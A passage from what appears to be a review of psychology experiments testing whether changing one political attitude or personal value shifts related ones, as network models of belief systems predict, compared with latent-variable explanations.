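A second experiment used more closely related opinions. Some of its 1,087 participants were asked whether employers could refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and others whether employers "who have deeply held religious convictions" could do so. The extra words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. Answers about marriage licences, same-sex marriage and school prayer did not change appreciably, although they correlated with the hiring answer and with one another at 0.3 to 0.7. This looks like better evidence against a network, though the extra words may have changed the question more than participants' attitudes.

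In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) found the opposite in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They first estimated a network from people's attitudes and registered their predictions. They then used messages to change attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more. A network model predicts this pattern, whereas a change in one common cause would affect attitudes according to their loadings, not their distance from the target. However, the messages may also have directly influenced attitudes to closely related topics.

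Other work gives less support to the network prediction. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, an experiment with 2,414 Americans, facts about income inequality and social mobility greatly changed the beliefs they addressed but not the related ones, even though some participants had been told that the two issues were linked. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, observes that researchers often look for such effects but rarely find them, and that most don't publish their failed attempts. If so, the published record makes dynamic constraint look more common than it is.

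Values may be more tightly connected than political opinions. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues changed how important one set of social values was to people. Compatible values became more important, opposing values became less important, and values at right angles to the changed set on the circle stayed the same. A network model in which values support or conflict with each other predicts this pattern, but so does a model with two latent variables if the intervention moved people along one of them. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to change a single value without appealing to the broader motivation behind it.

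Researchers could apply VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test to experiments that try to change people's values, with the intervention as Z. The review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* covers 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory, which generally produced small to medium changes. Small effects would make proportionality hard to test without large samples.

Daniel, Bardi and colleagues studied development without an intervention in *Value incoherence precedes value change*. They found that children and adolescents who gave similar priority to conflicting values were more likely to report different values later. They suggest that changing one value may lead to other changes that restore coherence. This fits a network model, but careless answers could also make a child's values look both incoherent and unstable.
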